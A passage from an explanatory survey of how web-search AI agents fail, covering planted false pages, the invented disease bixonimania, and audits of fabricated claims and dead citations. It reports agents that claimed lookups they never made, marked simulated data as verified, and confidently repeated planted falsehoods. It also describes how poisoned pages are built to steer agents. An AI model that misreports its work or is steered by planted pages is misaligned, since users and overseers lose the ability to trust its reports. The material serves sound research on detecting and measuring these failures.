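An attacker on the real web can't usually choose where a page ranks. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* compared planted pages that the agent was certain to see with pages it had to find itself. The test used 641 triplets of a BrowseComp question, its true answer and a false answer. The false answers were mistakes that four GPT and Gemini models had made on the same questions while using web search, so they were at least plausible. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then wrote pages supporting them.

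In the first experiment, the researchers forced one of these pages into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. About 80% of final answers matched the false answer exactly, and this share varied little with which search returned the page. Accuracy fell from above 20% to nearly zero. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence than without the planted page. After reading it, they tended to look for confirmation, and they often gave the false answer even when they found none.

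In the other experiments, Salesforce planted the pages among more than 100,000 clean documents and let the search engine rank them. A single "very specific" page met every condition in the question. For Marlock, such a page might name someone else as the former port safety inspector who became Eastmere's deputy harbour master in June 2023. The "generic" version split the question into three facts and gave each its own page, so one page might link the wrong name only to port inspection.

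With the very specific pages, gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. With the generic pages, it gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time. The small difference suggests that an attacker doesn't need to guess the exact question. But Salesforce planted three generic pages for every very specific one, and it derived the facts in the generic pages from the test questions. An attacker who knew only the general topic would probably do worse.

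The success rates may also include answers that the planted pages did not cause. The false answers were mistakes that other models had already made, so gpt-oss-120b might have given some of them anyway, and Salesforce does not report how often it did so with the clean collection. The 12.9-point fall in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm. Most of the remaining planted answers probably replaced other wrong answers.

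If the agent believed the very specific pages it found about as often as those Salesforce forced it to see, it found one in only about 29% of runs (22.9 divided by 80). On these numbers, the agents were protected mainly because they usually didn't find the page. That protection may be weaker for an obscure person like Marlock, because fewer genuine pages compete with the planted one.

Salesforce sells AI agents and recommends its own "trust layer" as a defense, but it did not test that defense in this study. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-120b wrote the false pages and was also one of the two agents that read them, because models might be especially likely to accept text in their own style.

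### Disreputable, irrelevant or false

A page can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how trustworthy it looks. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested three properties separately: trustworthiness (whether the page looks credible from its style and web address), relevance (whether it addresses the query) and factuality (whether its claims are true). They replaced the search engine with a model that writes one new page for each query. For untrustworthy pages, the model used addresses from a list of fake and misleading sites.

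The researchers varied one property at a time, making 0%, 50% or 100% of the pages good on that property and all of them good on the other two. They ran twelve systems on 400 questions, half from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, and half from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer.

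| System | All pages good | All look untrustworthy | All irrelevant | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, low effort | 19.5 | 23.0 | 37.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | 13.8 | 10.2 | 23.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 nano, high | 12.2 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 15.0 | 15.5 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 12.0 | 11.5 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
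| SpiqaDR | 30.5 | 29.8 | 52.2 | 79.8 |
| Search-R1 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| AutoRefine | 14.4 | 16.0 | 31.1 | 65.0 |
| ASearcher | 41.5 | 44.0 | 42.8 | 45.8 |
| DR-Tulu | 28.4 | 20.5 | 33.8 | 59.1 |
| DR-Tulu, reasoning off | 20.6 | 21.6 | 73.9 | 66.9 |

Untrustworthy-looking pages produced few extra wrong answers because their contents were still true. Changes in how often systems answered correctly, abstained or ran out of searches show which ones noticed the warning signs. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, answered correctly about as often as before (79.0%, compared with 80.2%) and never abstained. GPT-5 mini at low effort abstained in 22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 calls in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%. The test included no false pages that also looked disreputable, so it can't show how often noticing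 the signs would have prevented an error.

False pages did more damage than irrelevant ones to almost every system. SpiqaDR, another small open model, abstained in 38.0% of runs when the pages were irrelevant and in 15.2% when they were false. Unlike an irrelevant page, a false one appears to answer the question, which may also explain why Salesforce's agents searched less after reading a planted page. GPT-5 nano at medium effort used up its searches in 25% of runs with irrelevant pages but in only 1.5% with false ones.

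When every page was false, the systems could answer correctly only from memory or by luck. On average, they correctly answered 34% of the HotpotQA questions and 0.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Without search, the same models could answer many of the HotpotQA questions but almost none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. An agent filling in a record about Marlock would have no such memory to rely on.

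When half of the pages were false, an agent that searched several times could look for the answer that kept recurring, because the true pages all drew on the same evidence while the false ones shared no common account. GPT-5 mini at medium effort was right in 68.2% of runs, down from 81.0% with only true pages. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 51.0%. This method would be harder to use on the real web, where false pages often copy one another.

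Rousseau and colleagues also gave the systems credit for abstaining. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the product of the shares of pages that looked trustworthy, were relevant and were true. If all the pages look trustworthy and are relevant but half are false, abstaining scores half a point, so an agent gains by answering only when it is more than 50% confident.

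Under this scheme, GPT-5 mini at high effort scored 0.96, averaged over the three conditions with no good pages on one property, while Search-R1 scored 0.37. But running out of searches earns the same credit as abstaining, and GPT-5 mini ran out in nearly a third of runs even when all the pages were good. GPT-5 nano at low effort scored 0.83 at less than a twentieth of the cost.

The simulated search returned only one page at a time, so the agents never saw a true page and a false one in the same results. Shah and Ozgur tested the more realistic situation in which both appear together.

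### An invented eye condition on the live web

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids after too much screen time. They published two blog posts, the first in March, and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) in April and May.

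The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers included an explicit statement that it was made up.

Chris Stokel-Walker reported on the invented disease, bixonimania, in a *Nature* feature in April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the chatbot replies from April 2024 that the feature quoted. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some replies answered questions that named the condition, and others answered questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light.

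In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she gave a chatbot only the symptoms, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

The experiment shows that a false claim can spread from a few planted pages to widely used chatbots, but not how often this happens. Osmanovic Thunström's team had no control, such as a second invented disease that they never published. Jung and Gonen found that models without search supplied a meaning for about a third of invented names, so a chatbot might have described bixonimania even if nothing had been planted. Gemini mentioned blue light, which matches the planted story and makes that less likely, but the detail could have come from the question.

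The chatbots could have picked up the claim from live search or from their training data, and Osmanovic Thunström mentions both. Planted text can affect a model's replies through training alone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarizes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful replies rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

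The dates suggest that the earliest chatbot replies about bixonimania came from web search rather than training data. The name was first published in mid-March 2024, and preparing and training a large model usually takes months, so the name could hardly have been in the training data of a chatbot people were using in April. The April replies may also have relied on the blog posts alone, since the first preprint appeared on 26 April and the second in May. This complicates the usual reading that the chatbots ignored obvious jokes in the preprints. Logs of the pages each chatbot opened would settle where the replies came from, as would asking the same questions with search turned off.

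People repeated the claim too. In March 2026 the medical journal *Cureus* retracted a paper on dark circles around the eyes by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra. The journal said that three of the paper's references were irrelevant, including one to a "fictitious disease" (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, *Retraction*, 2026). The three researchers disagree with the decision. Before the retraction, an agent that looked for a second source on bixonimania could have found one in a peer-reviewed journal. This is the copying problem from the penalty example, since both sources go back to the same invention.

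### Has a faithful agent made an error?

Some people would say that an agent which accurately reports a false page has done its job, and that whoever wrote the page is at fault. Studies that check only whether a cited page supports the claim apply this standard in practice. An agent also can't phone the council or inspect the harbour. If it trusted its memory whenever a source disagreed, it would go back to filling in outdated answers such as Ada Quill.

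The *DeepStress* results give this position some support. When every page was false, agents got credit for correct answers they remembered. But those answers would count as fabrications in a factual record, because no retrieved page supported them.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write false evidence and revise it over several rounds. Human experts judged 89.5% of it credible. The researchers gave this evidence to seven models, with no searching involved, and asked them to rate their belief in the false claims from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose by 93% on average. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91, but cruder evidence made by an earlier method lowered it slightly, to 1.72.

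On the opposing view, judging sources is part of a search agent's job. People use a search agent to avoid reading and comparing the pages themselves, and a database field has no room for a warning that the source looked doubtful. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, treats the bixonimania replies as harm caused by the chatbots. The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it carries little authority. But the question of whether an AI should judge its sources also arises for any AI-written reference work that draws on unreliable sites, as Grokipedia does.

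Shah and Ozgur offer better evidence for this view. Their prompt warned the agents that some articles might contain fabrications and told them to compare several sources where possible. The true articles were usually in the same search results, and people using the same tool found the right answers. GPT-4o stopped after one article, so it failed to follow its instructions even if it copied the figure accurately.

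GPT-5's error on the penalty question is even harder to excuse in the runs where it had read truthful articles as well as the planted one, because it repeated the planted figure and ignored the other articles. An accurate account of everything it had read would have included both figures and noted that only one article gave the higher one. Likewise, a chatbot that opened a bixonimania preprint stating that the paper was made up, and then described the disease as real, would have misreported its source.

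The defense works best when an agent has searched properly and every page it can find makes the same false claim. A careful person with the same pages would probably have made the same mistake. For someone maintaining a database, the right fix depends on why the agent got the record wrong. Blocking the site that published the $8.7 million figure would help with an agent that stops at the first result. It would do little for an agent that reads the correct figure in several articles and still writes down the wrong one, because the next false page will come from a different site.

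## Step-by-step audits of how agents go wrong

An agent that reported the false $8.7 million penalty might have stopped at the first result, or it might have read the correct figure and not used it. The answer is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires reading the trajectory. This takes a long time, because the failed runs in *SearchAuditor* average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. Researchers therefore leave much of the reading to language models, whose mistakes affect the results.

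### Checking every claim and action

Zhan and colleagues audited six search agents, five of them commercial. The commercial agents offered no affordable, structured logs, so the team rebuilt each trajectory from the plans, notes and links that the agent's web page displayed. A model then split the text into claims, such as "Marlock took office in June 2023", and actions, such as "search the council minutes for his appointment". It also split the user's request into separate conditions.

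The audit program first checks whether sources support each claim, using the cited pages for claims in the final report and the agent's whole retrieval history for claims in its notes. It cuts the pages into blocks of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to the claim. A small model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, passes the claim if it is more than 99% confident that the blocks support it. A larger model decides the remaining cases.

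Claims without support get a second check. For a cited claim in the report, the program searches everything else that the agent retrieved, which separates misattributions from fabrications. A claim in the notes may be a reasonable conclusion from earlier findings, so the program compares it with claims that have already passed and records a fabrication only if they don't justify it. The grounding score is then

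(fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims.

Suppose each of the ten fields in Marlock's record is one claim. The law degree and Ada Quill's name are fabrications and the starting date is a misattribution, so the score is 3/10. The hurdler's birthday and the outdated end of term pass because the cited pages support them. The score therefore counts one correct entry as an error and misses two false ones.

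Grounding is the G in PING. The P stands for propagation, where the agent plans an action around an earlier false claim. For example, after noting the invented law degree, it might look for Marlock in a register of lawyers. The I stands for intent, which covers conditions the agent never addresses and actions that stray from the request, such as looking up the hurdler's medals.

The N stands for noise-induced errors, where the agent retrieves relevant evidence and doesn't use it. To measure this, the program groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. A group counts as used if any passage in it supported one of the agent's claims. Each unused group adds a penalty of

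size × number of less relevant groups that the agent used ÷ relevance rank.

If an agent ignores the top-ranked group of three passages but uses four less relevant groups, it adds 3 × 4 ÷ 1, or 12, to the total. Ignoring a group of three ranked sixth while using one lower-ranked group adds only 3 × 1 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Dividing the total by an estimate of the worst possible total gives a noise score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the agent left good evidence unused, which can happen even if it makes no false claims.

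### The rates, and what they apply to

The table shows results on DeepHalluBench's 100 tasks. The shares of claims cover both the agents' notes and their final reports. Grok's web page doesn't display its plans, so two of its entries are blank.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Grounding score | Noise score | Conditions neglected | Actions built on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
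| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity have almost the same grounding score, but OpenAI's agent fabricates more and Perplexity's misattributes more. The difference matters to reviewers because they can repair a misattributed claim by finding the right page in the source ledger, but the ledger contains no support for a fabricated one. Salesforce's agent fabricates relatively little but misattributes about one claim in five. Its low noise score may only mean that it retrieves less and so has less to overlook.

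These error rates come from queries chosen to be difficult, so they are more useful for comparing agents on hard tasks than for predicting how many errors an ordinary request will produce. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from three existing benchmarks and kept the 75 on which those agents made the most errors. They then added the 25 altered queries that have no answer.

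The checker makes mistakes too. It agreed with human labels 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, and 87.3% of the time on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Its error rate of nearly 13% on SciFact-Open is about as high as the fabrication rates in the table. The team told the larger model to assume support in ambiguous cases, so the true fabrication rates could be higher.

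Zhan and colleagues also had two annotators review 20 trajectories, and they rewrote their prompts until the share of units with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%. They seem to have measured this improvement on the same 20 trajectories they used to rewrite the prompts, so the checker would probably do worse on new ones. Checker error could explain the small difference between Perplexity's and Salesforce's fabrication rates, but probably not the difference between OpenAI's and Salesforce's misattribution rates.

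### Where failed searches went wrong

Zhan and colleagues counted every error, including harmless ones, while the *SearchAuditor* team looked for the one decision that led to a wrong answer. They ran eight open-weight models on five sets of hard search questions, each with one tool for searching and another for opening pages. Of the 3,288 runs that ended in a gradable answer, 1,674 were wrong. The *SearchAuditor* team kept 1,243 of these, excluding runs in which, for example, the search tool had failed or several errors seemed equally to blame.

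For each failed run, an annotator marked the earliest decision that led to the failure and assigned it a single cause. The last column shows how far through the run this decision typically came.

| Cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Settled on, dropped or compared possible answers badly | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for a key piece of evidence | 22.8% | 40% |
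| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that breaks a stated condition | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a snippet or a weak source without checking it | 16.5% | 59% |
| Entity–relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, role or date | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, for no more specific reason | 3.0% | 100% |

Misbinding includes entity conflation, such as assigning the hurdler's birthday to Marlock. Annotators used the "unsupported answer" label only when no other cause fitted, so a run that went wrong because of a bad source and ended in a guess counts under the bad source. The 3% for unsupported answers is therefore consistent with the much higher fabrication rates that Zhan and colleagues found.

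In a quarter of the failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved, usually before or at the decisive error. Some of these matches may be accidental, because a surname can appear on a page unrelated to the question. But together with the low share of coverage gaps, they suggest that agents mishandle evidence more often than they fail to look for it.

Searching more may change the kind of failure. Coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures for the models that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. Across the eight models, the correlation between the amount of searching and the share of failures caused by coverage gaps was −0.88. However, the models also differ in size and training, which could explain some of the pattern. And because these are shares of failures, they don't show whether more searching reduced the total number.

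Only one person labelled each run, after Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested where to look. The team doesn't report how often two people would have chosen the same cause, and causes such as candidate mismanagement and constraint neglect must often be hard to tell apart.

In one of the runs, the crossword case mentioned earlier, Kimi-K2.6 had to find the surname of a person who had studied economics and dreamt of living in America. A 2022 article described how trolls, including an old school senior, had mocked the person's looks. The person's spouse was born in America, and the spouse's father had his own investment firm.

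The agent began with three sensible searches, one for each group of clues. The results included a snippet from a crossword-solver site that repeated the trolling clue and described the person as a South Sudanese economist. The agent then put "South Sudanese economist" into all three of its next queries. The annotator marked this as the decisive error because only the snippet supported that description.

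Three searches later, the agent had settled on a prominent South Sudanese economist. It noted that it still had to confirm the trolling, the 2016 interview and the spouse's background, which were most of the clues. But it included his name in every query meant to confirm them, so the searches could no longer lead to anyone else. After 37 messages, the agent gave his surname instead of the correct answer, Chikwe.

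Many of the agent's notes about the economist were probably true, and a claim-by-claim check would have passed those. The agent's mistake was its choice of queries. A guarded pipeline could catch it with a rule that a snippet alone can't establish who someone is.

### Outdated facts and mixed-up details

The questions in these audits come from benchmarks. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agent products such as Claude Code and Codex on 94 tasks from seven companies. Eleven of the tasks required the agent to research current technology topics on the web and write a report. One was to find out what had become of AI agent start-ups that had raised over $100 million.

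Lu and colleagues sorted the retrieval failures on these research tasks into five classes, with these approximate shares: imprecise retrieval (35%), "factual hallucination" (30%), rigid search strategies (15%), "attribution confusion" (10%), and a bias towards positive information (10%).

Their example of factual hallucination looks like a stale fill-in. Asked about the Series F funding round of Harvey AI, a legal software company, Claude Opus 4.6 gave outdated figures from the Series D round without any hint of doubt. Every figure was far off. The old figures might have come from training or from an old page. "Factual hallucination" is also a broader term than stale fill-in, so 30% is better read as an upper limit on the share of stale fill-ins than as an estimate.

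Attribution confusion, which means mixing up details about where a fact belongs, is the closest of the five classes to misattribution. It made up about 10% of the failures that Lu and colleagues classified in reports. That share isn't comparable with the much higher rate of misattribution in DeepHalluBench, where most agents misattributed about as many claims as they fabricated, because Zhan and colleagues counted individual claims. Lu and colleagues also had only 11 tasks, so a few unusual reports could shift the shares.

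The bias towards positive information produces errors that no citation check would find. None of the models reported that Robin AI, another legal software company, had gone through a distressed sale. Lu and colleagues attribute the omission to ordinary searches, which tend to bring up success stories. Similarly, a record of Marlock's career could have a sound source for every entry and still leave out a suspension.

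### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which early false claims lead to later ones. To measure it, they linked two errors if the earlier one implied the later one, or if the agent planned an action around the earlier one. They could do this for three agents. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a link came in the first third of the run.

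This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first error in a linked pair has to come before the second. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one lands in the first third with probability 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. Some links may also be simple repetition, such as a false date copied from the notes into the report. In the table above, agents based fewer than 2% of their actions on false claims.

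To show that an early error causes a later one, researchers have to change the early step and see what happens. *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) comes close to this test with 302 research tasks, each a chain of about four parts. It compares agents that had to complete the whole chain with agents that received the correct answer to the first part. All eight systems did better when given that answer. The share of tasks completed rose from 9.9% without it to 15.6% with it for GPT-5 with a search tool, and from 6.0% to 10.6% for o3.

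So failing the first part makes an agent less likely to succeed later. But a correct start also saves the agent work, which could explain some of the gain. The VeriGUI Team ran each test only once, with models from 2025. Even with a correct start, every system failed more than 80% of the tasks, so errors in the first part explain only some of the failures.

*SearchAuditor* tested whether failed runs could be repaired, using 213 wrong answers by Kimi-K2.6 on LiveBrowseComp, the test built from recently published facts. GPT-5.5, following the paper's auditing procedure, identified a decisive error in each run and wrote specific advice on what to do differently. The agent then resumed from that point with the advice added. It reached the right answer in 17.4% of cases, compared with 5.6% when it resumed from the same point with only a general hint to reconsider, and 9.4% when it started again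 from the original question.

The specific advice clearly helped, because the runs with the general hint resumed from the same place. GPT-5.5 may have helped solve the task as well as diagnose the error. It also had the information that the original answers were wrong, which nobody has when a real agent finishes a record.

The agent succeeded less often with the general hint than with a fresh start, which suggests that an agent does worse when it keeps its earlier steps. But the gap was only 12 successes against 20, and for Quest-35B, the other model tested, it was 14 against 15 out of 300.

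Sometimes the cause is plain from the task itself. Lu and colleagues describe agents that calculated appointment dates for clinical trials and picked the wrong day as Day 1. The agents counted forward from Day 1, so every later date was also wrong. An agent that calculates the end of Marlock's term from a wrong starting date will likewise get both dates wrong.

### Late and rare evidence

Zhan and colleagues found that agents used fewer passages from the later stages of a search, even when the later results were more relevant. They call this the "anchor effect" and suggest that agents stop attending to new information once early findings fill their context. But agents may also use fewer late results because those results repeat what they already have. For example, a fifth page that names Marlock as deputy harbour master is highly relevant but adds no new information.

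They also report a "homogeneity bias", in which agents prefer repeated evidence to evidence that appears only once. Among the most relevant quarter of passage groups, agents left 83.6% of the small groups unused and 74.4% of the large ones. All six agents left a larger share of the small groups unused. Such a preference would be a serious problem for factual records, because an outdated fact often appears on many pages and its correction on only one.

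The measurement method could produce this gap even if agents had no preference for larger groups. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger group has more chances to count. Agents used 16.4% of small groups. If each passage had that chance independently, agents would use a group of two about 30% of the time (1 − 0.836²), which is more than the 25.6% observed for large groups. Similar passages aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't rule out a preference. A direct test would put the same fact on one page in some runs and on five pages in others.

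In the only experiment on these patterns, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside Salesforce's agent on 20 queries. Their measures of late propagation, early evidence use and homogeneity bias hardly changed. They conclude that the patterns come from how the agent organizes its work, not from the model. They may be right, but the patterns would also persist after a change of model if they came partly from how they were measured.

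### Contradictions that agents passed over

The most important evidence in a trajectory is whatever contradicts what the agent is about to write. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They had Claude read each run in full and record the earliest error that led to the failure, anything before the failure that contradicted the error, and how the agents responded.

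Only some of these runs clearly involved searching the web. Magentic-One, which includes an agent that browses the web, produced 29 of them. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of "experts" for each question. In some of those runs, the agents reported lookups they had never made. The other seven came from a collection of runs by several systems.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Contradicting evidence appeared in 26 of the 29 Magentic-One runs.

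The 88% figure applies only to failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore contradictions in general. Suppose agents meet contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs. They act on it in 900 runs, 14 of which still fail, and ignore it in the other 100, all of which fail. Of the 114 failures, 88% would then involve ignored evidence, even though agents ignored it in only 10% of runs. Measuring the general rate would require auditing successful runs the same way.

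Wang and colleagues also didn't have humans check how consistently Claude applied their protocol. In the *SearchAuditor* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 read each trajectory in one pass and picked the same decisive step as the human annotator in only 32% of cases. Spotting a contradiction may be easier than choosing a decisive step, especially once the run is known to have failed. But the contradiction may have been much less obvious to the agent during the run, when the outcome was still unknown.

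In just over half of those 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This complicates the results, because some of these agents might have used the evidence if they had been able to continue. The fallback answer is also a separate danger for anyone who runs a database, because the surrounding software, as well as the agent, can put a false value into a record.

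Wang and colleagues locate errors much earlier in a run than the SearchAuditor team does. In the runs where they could measure it, the median first error came 18% of the way through, while the median decisive error in SearchAuditor came at 58%. The two studies covered different systems and defined errors differently. Wang and colleagues marked the first wrong belief that led to the failure, even if the agent could still easily have corrected it, while the SearchAuditor annotators marked the decision that established the failure. If an agent wrongly notes early on that Marlock is the hurdler but copies the birthday much later, the two methods could pick different steps in the same run.

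An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the mistaken belief, so the agents soon ran into the same problem in another form. A pipeline that returns a doubtful record to the agent with its old notes attached could easily get the same mistake again.

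## Audits of the sources cited in finished reports

Researchers need logs to follow an agent's steps, but most people who use a commercial search agent see only the finished text and its links. An outside auditor can still open each link and compare the page with the claim it's cited for. In Marlock's record, this check would reveal the wrongly cited starting date and the two entries without a source. It wouldn't show whether the agent made up the law degree or read it on a page it didn't cite.

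In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek conversations donated by 613 people, and put 1,000 of the ChatGPT prompts to newer models. They then used other models to split the answers into claims and look for support, first in the cited pages and then in the rest of the search results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the answer didn't cite. An auditor with only the finished answers would have counted those claims as unsupported.

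### Links that lead nowhere

A program can test whether a link works without judging what the page says, so auditors can check links in large numbers. Rao and colleagues checked the links in reports that ten systems wrote in response to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. As before, a dead link counts as invented, not stale, if the Wayback Machine has no copy. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

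| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Counted as invented | Invented, if the archive has 65% of vanished pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
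| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

When links are pooled within each group, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of theirs, and the eight models with simpler search invented 4.8%. Google's agent supplied 73% of the deep research links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with simpler search. Rao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deep research agents invent links more often, and suggest that errors compound over several rounds of searching.

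The comparison between two Google products built on the same model is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 4.8% with ordinary search and 13.3% in deep research mode. This is good evidence that Google's deep research product had a problem in 2025, but not that deep research generally does. The published range of 12.7% to 13.9% for Google's agent also understates the uncertainty, because it treats all 11,309 links as independent. The links come from about 100 reports, and those in the same report may fail together.

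### Are the invented rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out links that returned error 403, which usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. When they opened 383 of these links in a real browser, 16% showed the page and nearly all the rest showed a paywall or a block notice. An invented address on the same site might produce the same notice, so the count could have missed some invented links.

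Other features of the method raise the rates. Gaps in the archive make real pages look invented, as one of the paper's footnotes acknowledges, although the paper argues that they can also make invented links look stale. The main test also counted a link as dead if the site returned a "too many requests" error, but 109 of 110 such links worked in the browser check.

Gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive can make real links look hallucinated. Amani and colleagues used a similar method on the donated conversations and classed 3,277 of the links in ChatGPT's answers as hallucinated. ChatGPT's search tool had returned 3,190 (97%) of these, so the model almost certainly didn't invent them. Most were probably real pages that had since disappeared. The Wayback Machine had copies of only 45% of all the links that came from ChatGPT's search results and now lead to a "not found" error.

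A simple correction shows which of the ten rates depend most on the archive. Suppose the archive has a share *a* of the real pages that have vanished, and no copies of invented ones. If *s* is the stale rate, the rate of vanished real pages is *s*/*a*. With a dead-link rate of *d*, this leaves

invented rate = *d* − *s*/*a*.

The published figures assume that *a* is 100%. If *a* is 65%, about the lowest value consistent with the OpenAI agent's numbers, that agent's rate of invented sources falls from 3.5% to roughly zero. The Claude models' rate falls to 0.4%, but the rate for Google's agent stays above 10%. Even with the 45% coverage from the ChatGPT data, the rate for Google's agent would be about 7%.

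The figures for the four GPT models don't change, because none of their roughly 109 dead links had an archived copy. If those links had pointed to real pages, the archive would almost certainly have had some of them. The evidence that links were invented is therefore fairly strong for Google's agent and these GPT models, and weak for OpenAI's agent and the Claude models. None of the figures is a true lower bound.

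Rao and colleagues also tested 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, using questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8.2% were dead, with rates from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. They took these addresses from the search tools' output rather than the written answers, so the differences between fields probably reflect how often pages disappear or block visitors more than how often models make up links.

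Later models do better on this test. Using their 1,000 prompts, Amani and colleagues classed 1 of 534 links from GPT-5.3-chat as hallucinated, 6 of 4,406 from Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of the Claude links had come from its search results. Onweller and colleagues found that only one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed for any reason, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest failure rate among the leading models, at 5.9%. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) reports that references from this more recent model were easier to verify when it reasoned for longer.

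These results don't show whether Google has fixed its deep research product, because Onweller and colleagues ran Gemini inside their own agent. They also don't cover the models released in late 2026.

### Statements that no listed source supports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the content of answers with the sources they listed. The researchers put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. Of the questions, 168 came from a website about contested public issues (for example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"), and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology wrote the other 135.

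The team scored the answers on eight measures. Three concern the text: whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side, whether it does so with complete confidence, and what share of its statements are relevant to the question. Three concern the sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, and the share of sources needed to cover every supported statement. The last two are citation accuracy, which is the share of citations whose page supports the statement, and thoroughness, which is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes.

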